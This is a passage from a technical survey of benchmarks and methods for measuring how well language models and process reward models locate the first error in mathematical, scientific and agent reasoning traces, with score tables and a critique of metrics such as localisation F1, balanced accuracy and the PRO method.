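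Raising the threshold can only lower correct accuracy, but it can raise or lower error accuracy, because the PRM catches some errors it used to miss but stops too early, at a sound step, on other traces. Trace length also affects correct accuracy. If a PRM accepts 98% of sound steps and its mistakes are independent, it passes about 90% of sound five-step traces but only 74% of sound fifteen-step ones.

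Researchers choose thresholds in different ways:

- Zheng and colleagues used the threshold that gave the best F1 on GSM8K and kept it for the harder sets. This doesn't seem to have distorted their results much. For Skywork-PRM-7B, choosing the best threshold for each set would have raised F1 by at most about four points.
- *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses a fixed threshold of 0.5.
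- Pandit and colleagues tuned each PRM's threshold on 100 of their benchmark's 200 traces, and found that results could vary considerably with the choice. Their percentages for several PRMs fit a test on the other 100, of which only 18 would be sound. A single sound trace would then change correct accuracy by more than five points.

The first error can also be located without a threshold. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, treat each score as the probability that a step is correct, given that the earlier ones are. The probability that the first error is at step j is then the product of the scores before j, times one minus the score at j. For the cosine trace, this probability is 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.83 at step 2, and the probability of no error is 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02. One of their baselines picks the most probable position. This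 can give a different answer from a threshold. If four steps each score 0.6, a threshold of 0.5 finds no error, but the most probable position for the first error is step 0, at 0.40, compared with 0.13 for no error.

A PRM that locates errors better isn't necessarily more useful for other purposes. When Gadetsky and colleagues used each of ten PRMs to choose the best of eight solutions, the average accuracy of the chosen answers was always between 60.0% and 60.8%, although some of these PRMs score very differently on ProcessBench. Choosing an answer only requires a rough ranking of whole solutions, but a reviewer who wants to know what went wrong needs the error's location.

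### Near misses

Error accuracy gives no credit for a near miss. A critic that names step 3 when the error is at step 2 scores the same as one that approves the whole trace, although only the first tells the reviewer that something is wrong and roughly where to look. To separate these cases, Yeadon and colleagues sort each flawed trace by whether the critic's flag comes too early, at the right step, too late or not at all. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) measures how many steps separate a model's answer from a reference location supplied by another model.

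Tang and colleagues instead accept an answer within one step of the label on either side, because they found many traces where the exact step was debatable. They give three examples:

- In a problem about pastries, the annotator marked step 4, but Tang and colleagues think the real conceptual error begins in step 5, with a miscalculation.
- In a probability problem, the annotator marked step 2, but the solver had already overcounted the combinations in step 1.
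- In a remainder problem, the solver identifies a wrong pattern in step 3 and applies it in step 4, and either could count as the error.

Only the third example is ambiguous. In the first two, Tang and colleagues are saying that the label is wrong, and a tolerance is a crude way to deal with that. Near misses can also happen because a step looks fine until its consequences appear later, as *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out. Some errors also have no natural location. If a proof omits a necessary case, no particular step contains the mistake, so Pandit and colleagues told their annotators to mark the conclusion.

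A tolerance makes guessing much easier. If both the error and the guess are equally likely to be at any of n steps, the chance of an exact match is 1/n, and the chance of being within one step is (3n − 2)/n². These are 20% and 52% for a five-step trace, and 11% and 31% for a nine-step trace. Real errors aren't spread evenly, which makes guessing easier still. On GSM8K and MATH, many of them fall between steps 0 and 3. The extreme case is *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), a collection of records of AI agents doing scientific tasks, where 68.1% of first errors are at step 0, so always answering "step 0" gives 68.1% error accuracy.

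Localisation F1 partly protects against this, because a critic that flags every trace scores 0. It protects less well against a critic that solves the problem itself, notices that its answer differs from the trace's, and guesses an early step. Tang and colleagues guard against that by also requiring a successful correction. Together, the two changes mean that their scores can't be compared with the original ones. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scores 48.8 on Omni-MATH in one of Zheng and colleagues' tests and 20.0 in Tang and colleagues' version.

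Researchers can also score the critic's explanation of the error. In *MR-GSM8K* (2023), a person or a model judges this explanation, but only if the critic has found the right step.

### A label for every step

Pandit and colleagues asked annotators to judge every step, including those after the first error. The 200 traces, written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, contain 1,860 steps, and the annotators marked 58% of them correct. A trace took 90 minutes to grade on average, and three rounds of review followed.

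Pandit and colleagues count a step as wrong if it relies on an earlier mistake, even when its own logic is fine. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, has a similar rule and also labels each inherited error with the same type as the original. A later step that doesn't use the mistake, or that retracts it, can still count as correct.

These labels let a critic get credit for finding a second, unrelated error. But one early mistake can make most of a trace wrong, so a critic that overlooks it may lose credit for many steps. Long traces also count for more than short ones when researchers pool all the steps.

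A critic can be asked to label every step instead of giving only the index of the first error. The first step it labels wrong is then taken as its answer, but this change of prompt can change its score a lot. When Pandit and colleagues asked for step labels, Gemini 2.5 Pro's localisation F1 rose from 52.5 to 62.8, while that of Seed-OSS-36B, an open model, fell from 45.2 to 33.6.

### Whole proofs and repeated runs

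Many collections of graded proofs have no step labels, so researchers can score only a judge's verdict on the whole proof. Measuring how often a judge agrees with the experts is misleading because most proofs in these collections fail. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), experts passed 34.1% of the proofs in one benchmark and 21.6% in another. A judge that rejected every proof would agree with them 66% of the time on the first and 78% on the second.

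Naik and colleagues use balanced accuracy, the average of the share of sound proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. A grader that rejects every proof scores 50% on any collection. They count a proof as sound only if it received full marks (7 out of 7) or, where the dataset has no marks, a "correct" label. This measure let them show that one strict, step-by-step prompt was making models reject sound proofs. The models missed almost no flawed proofs with this prompt, but GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy dropped by 27.3 points.

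When a critic does much better on sound traces than on flawed ones, or the reverse, balanced accuracy penalises it less than a harmonic mean does. On Hard2Verify, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct passed 97.62% of sound traces and located 1.27% of first errors, which gave it a balanced accuracy of 49.4 and a localisation F1 of 2.5. Pandit and colleagues treat 50 as the result of random guessing on both measures. That is reasonable for judging whether a trace contains an error, but far too high for locating the error. Their traces average about nine steps, so a critic that flagged half the traces and chose steps at random would get a localisation F1 of only about 10.

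Balanced accuracy can also improve without any better checking of the reasoning. When Yeadon and colleagues gave eight models the correct final answer along with each physics solution, average balanced accuracy rose from 0.637 to 0.796. The models flagged 30 percentage points more of the wrong-answer solutions. But they showed no sign of improvement on flawed solutions with the right answer, where comparing answers couldn't help. The flagging rate for those solutions fell by 8 points (95% confidence interval −20 to +3).

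All these scores can hide how much a critic's verdict varies from run to run. Naik and colleagues therefore ask each model about the same proof three times with the same prompt, and report how often all three verdicts match, which they call self-consistency. This measure is demanding, because a model that gives its usual verdict 90% of the time on every proof will give the same verdict in three independent runs on only 73% of them. Smaller open models were at most about 10 points behind the frontier models in balanced accuracy, but up to 25 points behind in self-consistency.

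A critic that approved everything would be perfectly self-consistent, so self-consistency is useful only alongside an accuracy score. Inconsistency is easier to fix than a stable mistake, because a vote across several runs can reduce it. For Qwen3.5-35B on one set of proofs, combining twelve calls with varied prompts raised self-consistency from 76.8% to 92.0% and balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%.

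A stricter voting rule misses fewer errors but raises more false alarms. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* uses three inexpensive judges and compares accepting a proof when two pass it with accepting it only when all three do. Requiring all three raised the share of accepted proofs that were sound from 78.6% to 88.7% but lowered the share of sound proofs that were accepted from 81.9% to 58.5%.

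## How well do language models find the first error?

ProcessBench (Zheng et al., December 2024) reported an average localisation F1 of 61.9 for GPT-4o, where F1 is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with errors and accuracy on correct solutions. QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, scored 71.5, and OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9. The best open process reward model (PRM) then available, Skywork-PRM-7B, scored 42.1. A PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on the human labels in PRM800K scored 56.5.

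The two accuracies behind these averages show how each critic fails. The table gives them, in percent, for the easiest and hardest of the four problem sets.

| Critic | GSM8K: first errors located | GSM8K: sound traces passed | Omni-MATH: first errors located | Omni-MATH: sound traces passed | Average F1, all four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 88.9 | 97.9 | 74.8 | 91.7 | 87.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 81.6 | 95.3 | 55.7 | 68.0 | 71.5 |
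| GPT-4o | 70.0 | 91.2 | 45.2 | 65.6 | 61.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 72.5 | 96.9 | 28.2 | 90.5 | 58.0 |
| PRM trained on human labels | 53.1 | 95.3 | 29.8 | 86.3 | 56.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 61.8 | 82.9 | 14.0 | 41.9 | 42.1 |

On the hardest problems, Llama-3.3-70B and the PRM trained on human labels still accepted most sound traces but located fewer than a third of the errors. GPT-4o and QwQ-32B-Preview located more errors but rejected about a third of the sound traces. Skywork-PRM-7B rejected most sound traces and rarely located the error in flawed ones.

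Very weak critics failed in opposite ways. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct passed only 1% to 6% of sound traces, depending on the problem set. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct passed at least 98% of sound traces but located only 1% to 8% of errors. Their average F1 scores were similar, at 5.1 and 6.7, so F1 alone does not distinguish between these failures.

### Why prompted critics beat most PRMs in 2024

Zheng and colleagues attribute the critics' lead partly to their being able to reason before answering, and partly to most of the PRMs being trained on unreliable continuation-based labels. The second explanation fits the results well. On GSM8K, Skywork-PRM-7B had a slightly higher F1 than the PRM trained on human labels (70.8 against 68.2), but on Omni-MATH its F1 was much lower (21.0 against 44.3).

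Size also matters, though, because the PRMs had at most 8 billion parameters and most of the successful critics had several times as many. Among models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, a well-trained PRM was much better than a prompted critic. Prompted critics of that size scored between 5.1 and 32.6. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 19.9 as a prompted critic and 56.5 after Zheng and colleagues trained it as a PRM on human labels.

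The comparison between QwQ-32B-Preview and GPT-4o needs a similar correction, because QwQ's score of 71.5 comes from a majority vote over eight answers, while GPT-4o answered once. When QwQ gives a single answer, always choosing the most likely next word, it averages 49.1, well below GPT-4o. That method can work poorly for reasoning models, so 49.1 may understate QwQ's ability, but the vote clearly accounts for much of its lead. The o1-mini score also comes from a single answer.

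### Why scores fell on harder problems

All the critics in the table did worse as the problems got harder. A critic that cannot solve a problem has less basis for judging an attempt at it, and harder problems have longer traces, which create more chances for a false alarm. Less reliable labels on the hardest traces probably also account for some of the decline.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) estimates that guessing from position alone, without reading the steps, would locate the first error in about 19% of flawed ProcessBench traces from GSM8K and 22.5% from Omni-MATH. Qwen2.5-7B, asked for the first wrong step in a sample of 200 flawed traces from each set, found it in 52% and 33% of them. Its advantage over guessing was therefore 33 points on GSM8K but only about 10 on Omni-MATH. Skywork-PRM-7B's 14% on Omni-MATH is below the guessing rate,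 although the guessing estimate assumes that every trace contains an error, which gives it an advantage.

### ProcessBench in 2026

Newer models have mostly caught up with o1-mini without overtaking it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LSR-Ben*, ran several of them on ProcessBench with their extended reasoning ("thinking") switched off and on:

| Critic | F1, thinking off | F1, thinking on |
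|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.4 | 84.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.9 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.1 | 73.6 |

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 79.4 for GPT-5.4-Instruct and 79.3 for Claude 4.7 Opus. The critic they trained has only 4 billion parameters and scores 85.2. The highest score in their table is 87.9, which Zheng and colleagues measured for o1-mini two years earlier.

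Newer models must be losing some points for reasons other than wrong labels. o1-mini came out before the benchmark did, so it cannot have learned the labels, yet it scored 87.9, so at least that score is attainable. The newer models may apply a stricter standard than the annotators did and flag steps that are true but thinly justified. Differences in set-up also affect scores. Fan and colleagues measured 60.3 for Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a later reasoning version of the Qwen3-4B for which Sun and colleagues got 73.6. The later version is probably not 13 points worse at finding errors, so the gap more likely comes from the prompt or the way the answer was extracted.

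ProcessBench still separates weak critics from strong ones, but it is little help in ranking the strong ones. With thinking on, Qwen3-4B scores within 11 points of Gemini 3.8 Flash. On the science and logic traces that Sun and colleagues collected, the same two models are 32 points apart.

Harder problems still lower the scores, though usually by less than in 2024. GPT-4o's score that year was 26 points lower on Omni-MATH than on GSM8K. In the later tests, the gap was 21 points for GPT-5.4-Instruct, 12 for Claude 4.7 Opus and 10 for the trained 4-billion-parameter critic.

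Few of the 2026 results report error accuracy and correct accuracy separately. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) do so in *GPRM* for a 14-billion-parameter critic they trained to read the whole trace before judging each step. On Omni-MATH, it located 72.5% of first errors, almost as many as o1-mini, but passed only 78.3% of sound traces, compared with 91.7% for o1-mini. Most of its shortfall there came from false alarms. On GSM8K, its main weakness was locating errors. It passed 93.4% of sound traces but located only 62.3% of first errors, fewer than GPT-4o did in 2024.

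### Recent proofs by stronger solvers

The models that wrote the ProcessBench solutions are small or old by current standards, and most of its problems have a short final answer that a critic might work out or remember. Hard2Verify, a benchmark by Pandit and colleagues, removes most of that help. Its 80 problems come from ten competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam, and became public in 2024 or later. Frontier models wrote all the solutions, and 78.5% of the solutions answer open-ended questions, which mostly ask for a proof.

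Fifty-two annotators, 35 of them with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, spent over 500 hours on the labels. They marked a step correct only if it was true and sufficiently supported. If a solution used "follows similarly" for a second case, they had to check that it did.

| Critic | Sound traces passed (%) | First errors located (%) | Localisation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.6 | 62.7 | 69.7 |
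| gpt-oss-120B | 78.6 | 49.4 | 60.6 |
| o4-mini | 92.9 | 41.8 | 57.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.4 | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81.0 | 25.9 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 55.6 | 28.0 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.9 | 12.0 | 21.3 |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, an open process reward model, scores 78.3 on ProcessBench, about the same as GPT-5.4-Instruct, but less than half that on this benchmark. Judging from the percentages, only 42 of the 200 traces here are free of errors, so small differences in accuracy on them mean little.

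The weaker critics mostly failed by accepting wrong steps. Moving down Pandit and colleagues' ranking, the share of wrong steps caught falls towards zero and the share of correct steps accepted rises towards 100%. They looked more closely at Seed-OSS-36B, an open model, and found that it tended to accept claims with too little support. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro had shown that an identity held at a single point and then asserted that it held in general. The annotators rejected the step, but Seed-OSS-36B accepted it without mentioning the generalisation.

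Stronger critics usually notice that a trace is flawed but often name the wrong step. When GPT-5 labelled every step, it found something wrong in 93.7% of flawed traces, yet the published scores imply that its first flag was on the right step in only about 68%. GPT-5 would therefore be quite useful to a supervisor who only needs to reject bad proofs, but it would point one who wants to repair them to the wrong step about a quarter of the time.

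Both models became more lenient when asked to label every step instead of only identifying the first error. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 81% of error-free traces, up from 52%, and located almost the same share of errors, so its F1 rose. Seed-OSS-36B located about 20% of errors, down from 30%, and its F1 fell. Asking directly for the first error may encourage a model to report one even when the trace has none.

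Longer reasoning helped on the related task of labelling every step. When Pandit and colleagues raised gpt-oss-120B's reasoning effort from low to high, its score rose from 61.5 to 74.6. Voting across up to 16 quick answers from the smaller gpt-oss-20B gave almost no improvement, whereas QwQ-32B-Preview seems to have benefited greatly from voting on ProcessBench. gpt-oss-20B probably made mostly the same mistakes in every run.

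These are all 2025 models. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would probably score higher, but the ProcessBench results give little basis for estimating how much higher.

### Help from a reference solution

Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar found that language models had difficulty locating the first error in a student's worked solution even when given the reference solution (*LLMs cannot spot math errors, even when allowed to peek into the solution*, EMNLP 2025). This suggests that the difficulty isn't only due to being unable to solve the problem. Models did better when they first wrote a corrected version of the student's solution and used it as an aid.

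The cosine problem suggests why this might work. A reference solution could subtract 568° from 720° to get 152°, and none of its lines would correspond to the solver's faulty step 2. A corrected trace would keep steps 0 and 1 and first differ at step 2, which makes the error much easier to see. Part of the difficulty therefore seems to be matching two lines of argument, which is a separate skill from solving the problem.

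### Long reasoning traces

A reasoning model may write thousands of words, try several approaches and abandon some. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeltaBench, a benchmark of 1,236 reasoning traces by QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The traces cover mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning, and average about 4,400 tokens (word fragments). GPT-4 grouped the steps of each trace into sections, 16 on average, and people with master's or doctoral degrees marked which sections contained errors.

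The critic had to list all the faulty sections, so the scores use the ordinary F1 and can't be compared with localisation F1. GPT-4-turbo did best, with 40.8. It found 57% of the faulty sections, but only 37% of the sections it flagged were faulty. DeepSeek-R1 scored 28.4, and o1-mini scored only 19.9 despite having the highest score on ProcessBench. This difference is a good reason not to treat either benchmark as a general measure of a critic's ability.

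Length seems to account for much of the difficulty. The prompted critics did best on traces of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens and clearly worse on traces of 4,000 to 7,000. PRMs scored lower overall, but their scores varied less with length, which He and colleagues attribute to PRMs scoring one section at a time. The type of error also mattered. DeepSeek-V3 scored 36 on calculation errors and 23 on strategy errors, which often don't make any single line false.

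Models were also worse at checking their own work. DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower on its own traces than on those of other models, and QwQ-32B-Preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking had smaller drops. A model that checks its own trace may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error. But models also make different kinds of mistakes, so some of the gap could be because some models' traces are harder to check.

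All the critics in this test date from early 2025 or earlier, so their low scores are weak evidence about current models, which developers have trained much more heavily on long reasoning.

### Science and logic

LSR-Ben, a more recent benchmark by Sun and colleagues, covers fields outside mathematics. It has 3,595 traces by 15 models, in four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning. Three annotators labelled each trace, and when they disagreed, they could revise their labels after seeing one another's reasons. With thinking on, Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 64.4 across the nine fields, 20 points below its ProcessBench score. GPT-5.5 averaged 58.9. The best PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, averaged 37.4, which is unsurprising because it was trained only on mathematics.

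Sun and colleagues' breakdown shows that models miss many errors because they flag a sound step before reaching the first error. Their conclusion from the low error accuracies, that models tend to overlook errors, is therefore only half right. The next table separates these early flags from overlooked errors, with thinking off. The shares of errors located are what is left after subtracting both kinds of miss, and the correct accuracies are averages over the nine fields.

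| Critic | Sound traces passed (%) | First error located (%) | Flagged an earlier step (%) | Passed over the error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.5 | 51.3 | 24.3 | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.1 | 46.0 | 26.0 | 28.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.2 | 40.2 | 41.7 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 82.2 | 26.7 | 16.6 | 56.7 |

GPT-5.5 flagged a step before the first error more than twice as often as it missed the error, and it rejected nearly a third of the sound traces. The PRM had the opposite problem and missed more than half of the errors. So GPT-5.5 did not tend to approve nearly everything in this test, whereas weaker critics clearly did on Hard2Verify.

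Some of the early flags may be justified, since the annotators had bachelor's degrees and a strong model might notice a real flaw they missed. Nobody seems to have checked. Thinking raised GPT-5.5's average F1 by almost nine points, so the balance between its two kinds of mistakes may be different when it reasons at length. Without thinking, it missed 43% of computational errors but only about 16% of errors in background knowledge, probably because a calculation is hard to check without working it through.

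FindTheFlaws, a collection of datasets by Recchia and colleagues, covers medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, a constructed language with a formal grammar. Model performance varied widely across the datasets, and on some tasks human experts outperformed the best models tested. These tasks are particularly useful for oversight research because the experts can supply an answer key that the models cannot yet match.

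### Agents that use tools

An agent's trace includes actions, such as searching the web or changing a customer's booking, and some of them cannot be undone. Finding the first bad action in time therefore matters more than finding the first error in a mathematics problem. It may also be harder, because an agent often has to try something to learn how its environment works.

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 traces from five models working on question answering, web research, tool use and customer service. Annotators labelled each of the 8,509 agent steps as helpful, neutral or wrong, using "neutral" for reasonable exploration that achieved little. Two people labelled each trace independently and agreed on 89.1% of the steps.

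The best critic, Gemini 3 Flash with thinking on, labeled 81.6% of steps correctly but judged the first error correctly in only 65.8% of traces. On first errors, Kimi K2.5 scored 62.4% and GPT-5.2 scored 57.5%, both with thinking on. Most of the smaller open models scored around 40%. Fan and colleagues suggest that the first mistake is especially hard to identify because it sets off others. That may be true, but the gap between Gemini's two scores doesn't show it, because mistakes on individual steps add up. A critic that labels 81.6% of steps correctly would label five in a row correctly only 36% of the time if its mistakes were independent.

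This measure also combines traces with and without errors, so a critic that never reports an error gets credit for every error-free trace. That credit could be substantial, since 472 of the 1,000 traces completed their task. Llama-3.2-3B labeled only 35.3% of steps correctly but still scored 37.5% on first errors. Without separate accuracies for traces with and without errors, it is hard to know how much of a score near 40% reflects an ability to find mistakes.

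When labeling steps, both Gemini 3 Flash and the strongest open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, chose "helpful" too often, and the open model did so more. They had particular trouble with neutral steps, often mistaking them for helpful ones. Whether a search was useful may depend on what the agent does with the result several steps later.

Another test of agents, Agent Error Bench, uses tasks in a simulated household, an online shop and general web research. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 found the earliest wrong step in 28% of traces when asked for it directly. It found the step in only 18.7% when it searched by repeatedly halving the trace, and in 45% when used in a more elaborate debugging procedure. The 14-billion-parameter critic that they trained on mathematics reached 54% without training on agent traces. GPT-4.1 is an old baseline, but the result suggests that some skill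 at locating errors carries over from mathematics to agents.

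## Is the first step that looks wrong the step where the error was made?

Critics often notice that a solution is flawed but name the wrong step. One possible reason is that a wrong step can read well, and its consequences look absurd only a few lines later. Here is an invented illustration. Sam has 20% more marbles than Ana, and together they have 66. How many does Ana have? The answer is 30, which leaves Sam with 36. A solver writes:

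- **Step 0.** Sam has 20% more than Ana, so Ana has 20% fewer than Sam: A = 0.8S.
- **Step 1.** S + 0.8S = 66, so 1.8S = 66.
- **Step 2.** S = 66 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 36.67.
- **Step 3.** A = 0.8 × 36.67 ≈ 29.33, so Ana has about 29 marbles.

The mistake is in step 0. If S = 1.2A, then A = S/1.2, which is about 17% fewer than S. A critic that reads forward and stops at the first step it rejects may accept step 0 because it sounds right, and step 1 because it follows from step 0. It then names step 2 as the first error because the number of marbles isn't whole. But the division in step 2 is correct, since 66 ÷ 1.8 is about 36.67, and a correction that keeps steps 0 and 1 can't reach 30.

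The error was made in step 0, but this critic only noticed it at step 2. A more careful critic would have caught it at step 0, because that step can be checked without the later ones. If Ana had 100 marbles, Sam would have 120, and 80% of 120 is 96, not 100. Later steps give a critic new information mainly when an earlier step is a poor choice but not false, such as a strategy that leads nowhere. They can also help a critic that lacks the knowledge to judge a claim directly or doesn't work through it.

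### Looking one step ahead

*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* formalises this gap and proposes a method for dealing with it, called Progression-aware Reasoning Origin (PRO). For a problem q and a trace with steps b₁, …, bₙ, it defines two yes-or-no values for each step:

- **Incoming support:** Iᵢ = 1 if the problem and the earlier steps support bᵢ, and 0 otherwise.
- **Outgoing compatibility:** Oᵢ = 1 if bᵢ is a valid basis for the next step, bᵢ₊₁, and 0 otherwise.

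The mismatch set contains the steps that pass the first test and fail the second:

M = {i < n : Iᵢ = 1 and Oᵢ = 0}.

A critic that only reads forward stops at τ_seq, the smallest i with Iᵢ = 0. A critic that also uses the outgoing test stops at τ_exp, the smallest i that either has Iᵢ = 0 or belongs to M. Each is ∞ if no step meets its condition.

The first theorem states that τ_exp ≤ τ_seq for every trace, and that the inequality is strict for some traces. The second critic looks for the smallest number in a larger set, so it can't stop later than the first. The inequality is strict when every incoming test passes and one outgoing test fails, at step j, because then τ_seq = ∞ and τ_exp = j.

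The second theorem is that two traces can have identical incoming values, Iₖ(B) = Iₖ(B′) for all k, but different τ_exp. So no rule that uses only the incoming values can compute τ_exp for every trace.

Both theorems are correct, but they help very little in finding the origin of an error, and the researchers acknowledge that the results do not recover it. The first inequality would hold even if M were filled with random values. The second theorem nearly restates the definition, since τ_exp cannot be calculated without the outgoing values.

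If the problem and the earlier steps support every step in the example that proves strictness, the trace contains no error, and stopping at step j is a false alarm. This can easily happen because Oᵢ compares only two neighbouring steps. For example, a solver might write "3 packs of 4 pens make 12 pens" and then "2 packs of 5 pencils make 10 pencils". The second sentence is true but doesn't follow from the first, so on a strict reading the outgoing test fails.

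Stopping earlier can also mean stopping in the wrong place. If step k is the first false step, it usually doesn't follow from the sound step before it. Then Oₖ₋₁ = 0, and τ_exp is k − 1, one step too early. A score that accepts answers within one step of the label would hide this. In the marble trace, the outgoing test doesn't help with step 0, because step 1 follows from step 0.

The case for looking ahead is therefore empirical. Real critics overlook false steps, and the later text may give them a second chance.

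### From exposure back to origin

PRO uses the two tests as the start of a longer procedure, with the same language model doing all the work and no extra training:

1. **Test each step in both directions.** A step that fails the incoming test counts as suspicious immediately. A step in the mismatch set goes to the next stage.
2. **Look more closely at mismatches.** The model splits the step and its successor into smaller pieces and checks them again. If the conflict disappears, it clears the step. The earliest suspicious step that remains becomes the "detector" step, and if there is none, PRO reports that the trace is sound.
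3. **Search for the source.** The model reads the whole trace and proposes up to five candidates, always including the detector step. It rewrites each candidate, tests the rewritten version in both directions, and chooses a source using these results, the order of the steps and the rest of the trace.

Only the third stage could return to step 0 of the marble trace. In that stage's rewriting test, as the formula is written, the model compares a repaired step with the solver's old next step. If the model corrects step 0 to A = S/1.2, the old equation S + 0.8S = 66 no longer follows, so step 0 fails the test even though it is the source of the error. Step 0 can still be the final choice, because that choice also depends on other evidence.

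The most informative comparison is with *Graph of Verification* (GoV; Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a method that never looks ahead. It treats a solution as a graph of statements and checks each one after the statements it depends on, stopping at the first failure. The unit checked can be a single equation or a whole paragraph, and the critic can see either only the direct premises or everything it has already accepted. For ordinary written solutions, GoV checks one paragraph at a time and shows the critic all the paragraphs accepted so far.

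Having Qwen2.5-32B judge solutions one paragraph at a time, instead of in a single pass, was enough to raise the share of first errors it located from 22.4% to 55.0% on the Olympiad-level problems of OlympiadBench. The share of sound solutions it accepted fell from 90.0% to 79.9%. Many of the errors that a critic misses in a single pass can therefore be detected from the preceding text if the critic is made to consider each step. Fang and colleagues also noticed that in a single pass the model appeared in its output to check every equation, as instructed, but did not reliably do so.

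The next table compares GoV with PRO, using results from *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*. The GSM8K traces are the grade-school part of ProcessBench, and MedReason is a set of 450 medical traces, half of which contain a planted error.

| Traces and critic | GoV: sound traces passed (%) | GoV: first errors located (%) | PRO: sound traces passed (%) | PRO: first errors located (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
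| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-32B | 94.82 | 68.12 | 94.30 | 68.12 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-72B | 97.41 | 71.01 | 90.67 | 76.81 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.3-70B | 93.26 | 68.60 | 92.75 | 70.53 |
| MedReason, Qwen2.5-32B | 81.78 | 27.56 | 71.11 | 40.00 |
| MedReason, Llama-3.3-70B | 88.44 | 12.44 | 86.67 | 27.11 |

With Qwen2.5-32B on GSM8K, PRO did no better than GoV. Both methods located 141 of the 207 first errors, and GoV accepted one more error-free solution. With the 72-billion-parameter model, PRO located 12 more first errors than GoV but also rejected 13 more error-free solutions. GSM8K solutions are short, though, so an error has few steps in which to go unnoticed, and longer solutions would test the idea better.

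The medical results are more favourable to PRO. With Qwen2.5-32B, PRO located 90 of the 225 planted errors and GoV located 62, but PRO rejected 24 more sound traces. PRO's localisation F1 was about 51, compared with about 41 for GoV. PRO had a clearer advantage with Llama-3.3-70B, where it located more than twice as many errors as GoV and accepted almost as many sound traces.

One published case concerns a ten-year-old boy with type 1 diabetes. The planted error is an unsupported causal claim in step 2. Steps 3 and 4 read well, but step 5 refers to "furosemide-producing beta cells". Beta cells produce insulin, and furosemide is a diuretic. GoV selected step 5 as the error, while PRO selected step 2, which matches the label. But step 5 may contain a separate mistake, because it is hard to see how the claim in step 2 would lead a solver to write "furosemide".

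Another test uses number triangles. The solver adds each pair of neighbouring numbers to make a shorter row, and repeats this until one number remains. Starting with eight numbers takes 28 sums, and on these triangles Llama-3.3-70B scored 56.54 with PRO and 46.62 with GoV. With two starting numbers, it scored slightly lower with PRO than with GoV. The researchers take PRO's growing advantage as a sign that it helps more when an error's origin and exposure are further apart.

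That explanation doesn't fit the task. Fang and colleagues, who designed it, plant an error by changing one digit in one sum, so the error is visible on the line where it was made. Scores can fall as the problems get larger simply because more sums give the critic more chances to raise a false alarm. The baseline also looks weak. In Fang and colleagues' own tests with eight starting numbers, GoV scored 70.7 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 98.1 with the 72-billion-parameter one.

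The researchers also removed parts of PRO in turn, using Qwen2.5-32B on GSM8K:

| Version of PRO | First errors located (%) | Localisation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three parts | 56.28 | 68.64 |
| Without the outgoing test | 58.94 | 69.28 |
| Without the closer look at mismatches | 50.72 | 64.51 |
| Without the search for the source | 44.93 | 57.78 |
| Complete | 68.12 | 79.10 |

Two of the partial versions did worse than the version with none of the parts. Adding the outgoing test and the closer look without the final search lowered the share of errors located by 11 points. This would be expected if the outgoing test often stops a step too early and the final search has to correct this. The complete method matches GoV's earlier result with the same model.

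### Tracing a step to its premises

GoV shows the critic everything it has accepted so far, but a step usually depends on only some of it. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) introduces PARC, a method in which a model lists the earlier steps that each step needs. The critic then checks the step's calculation in isolation and its logic against only those premises.

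PARC distinguishes a native error, which is wrong in itself, from an accumulation error, which is a valid step built on a wrong premise. In the marble trace, step 0 is a native error and the later equations are accumulation errors. A critic that used these labels correctly would not identify the division in step 2 as the source of the error.

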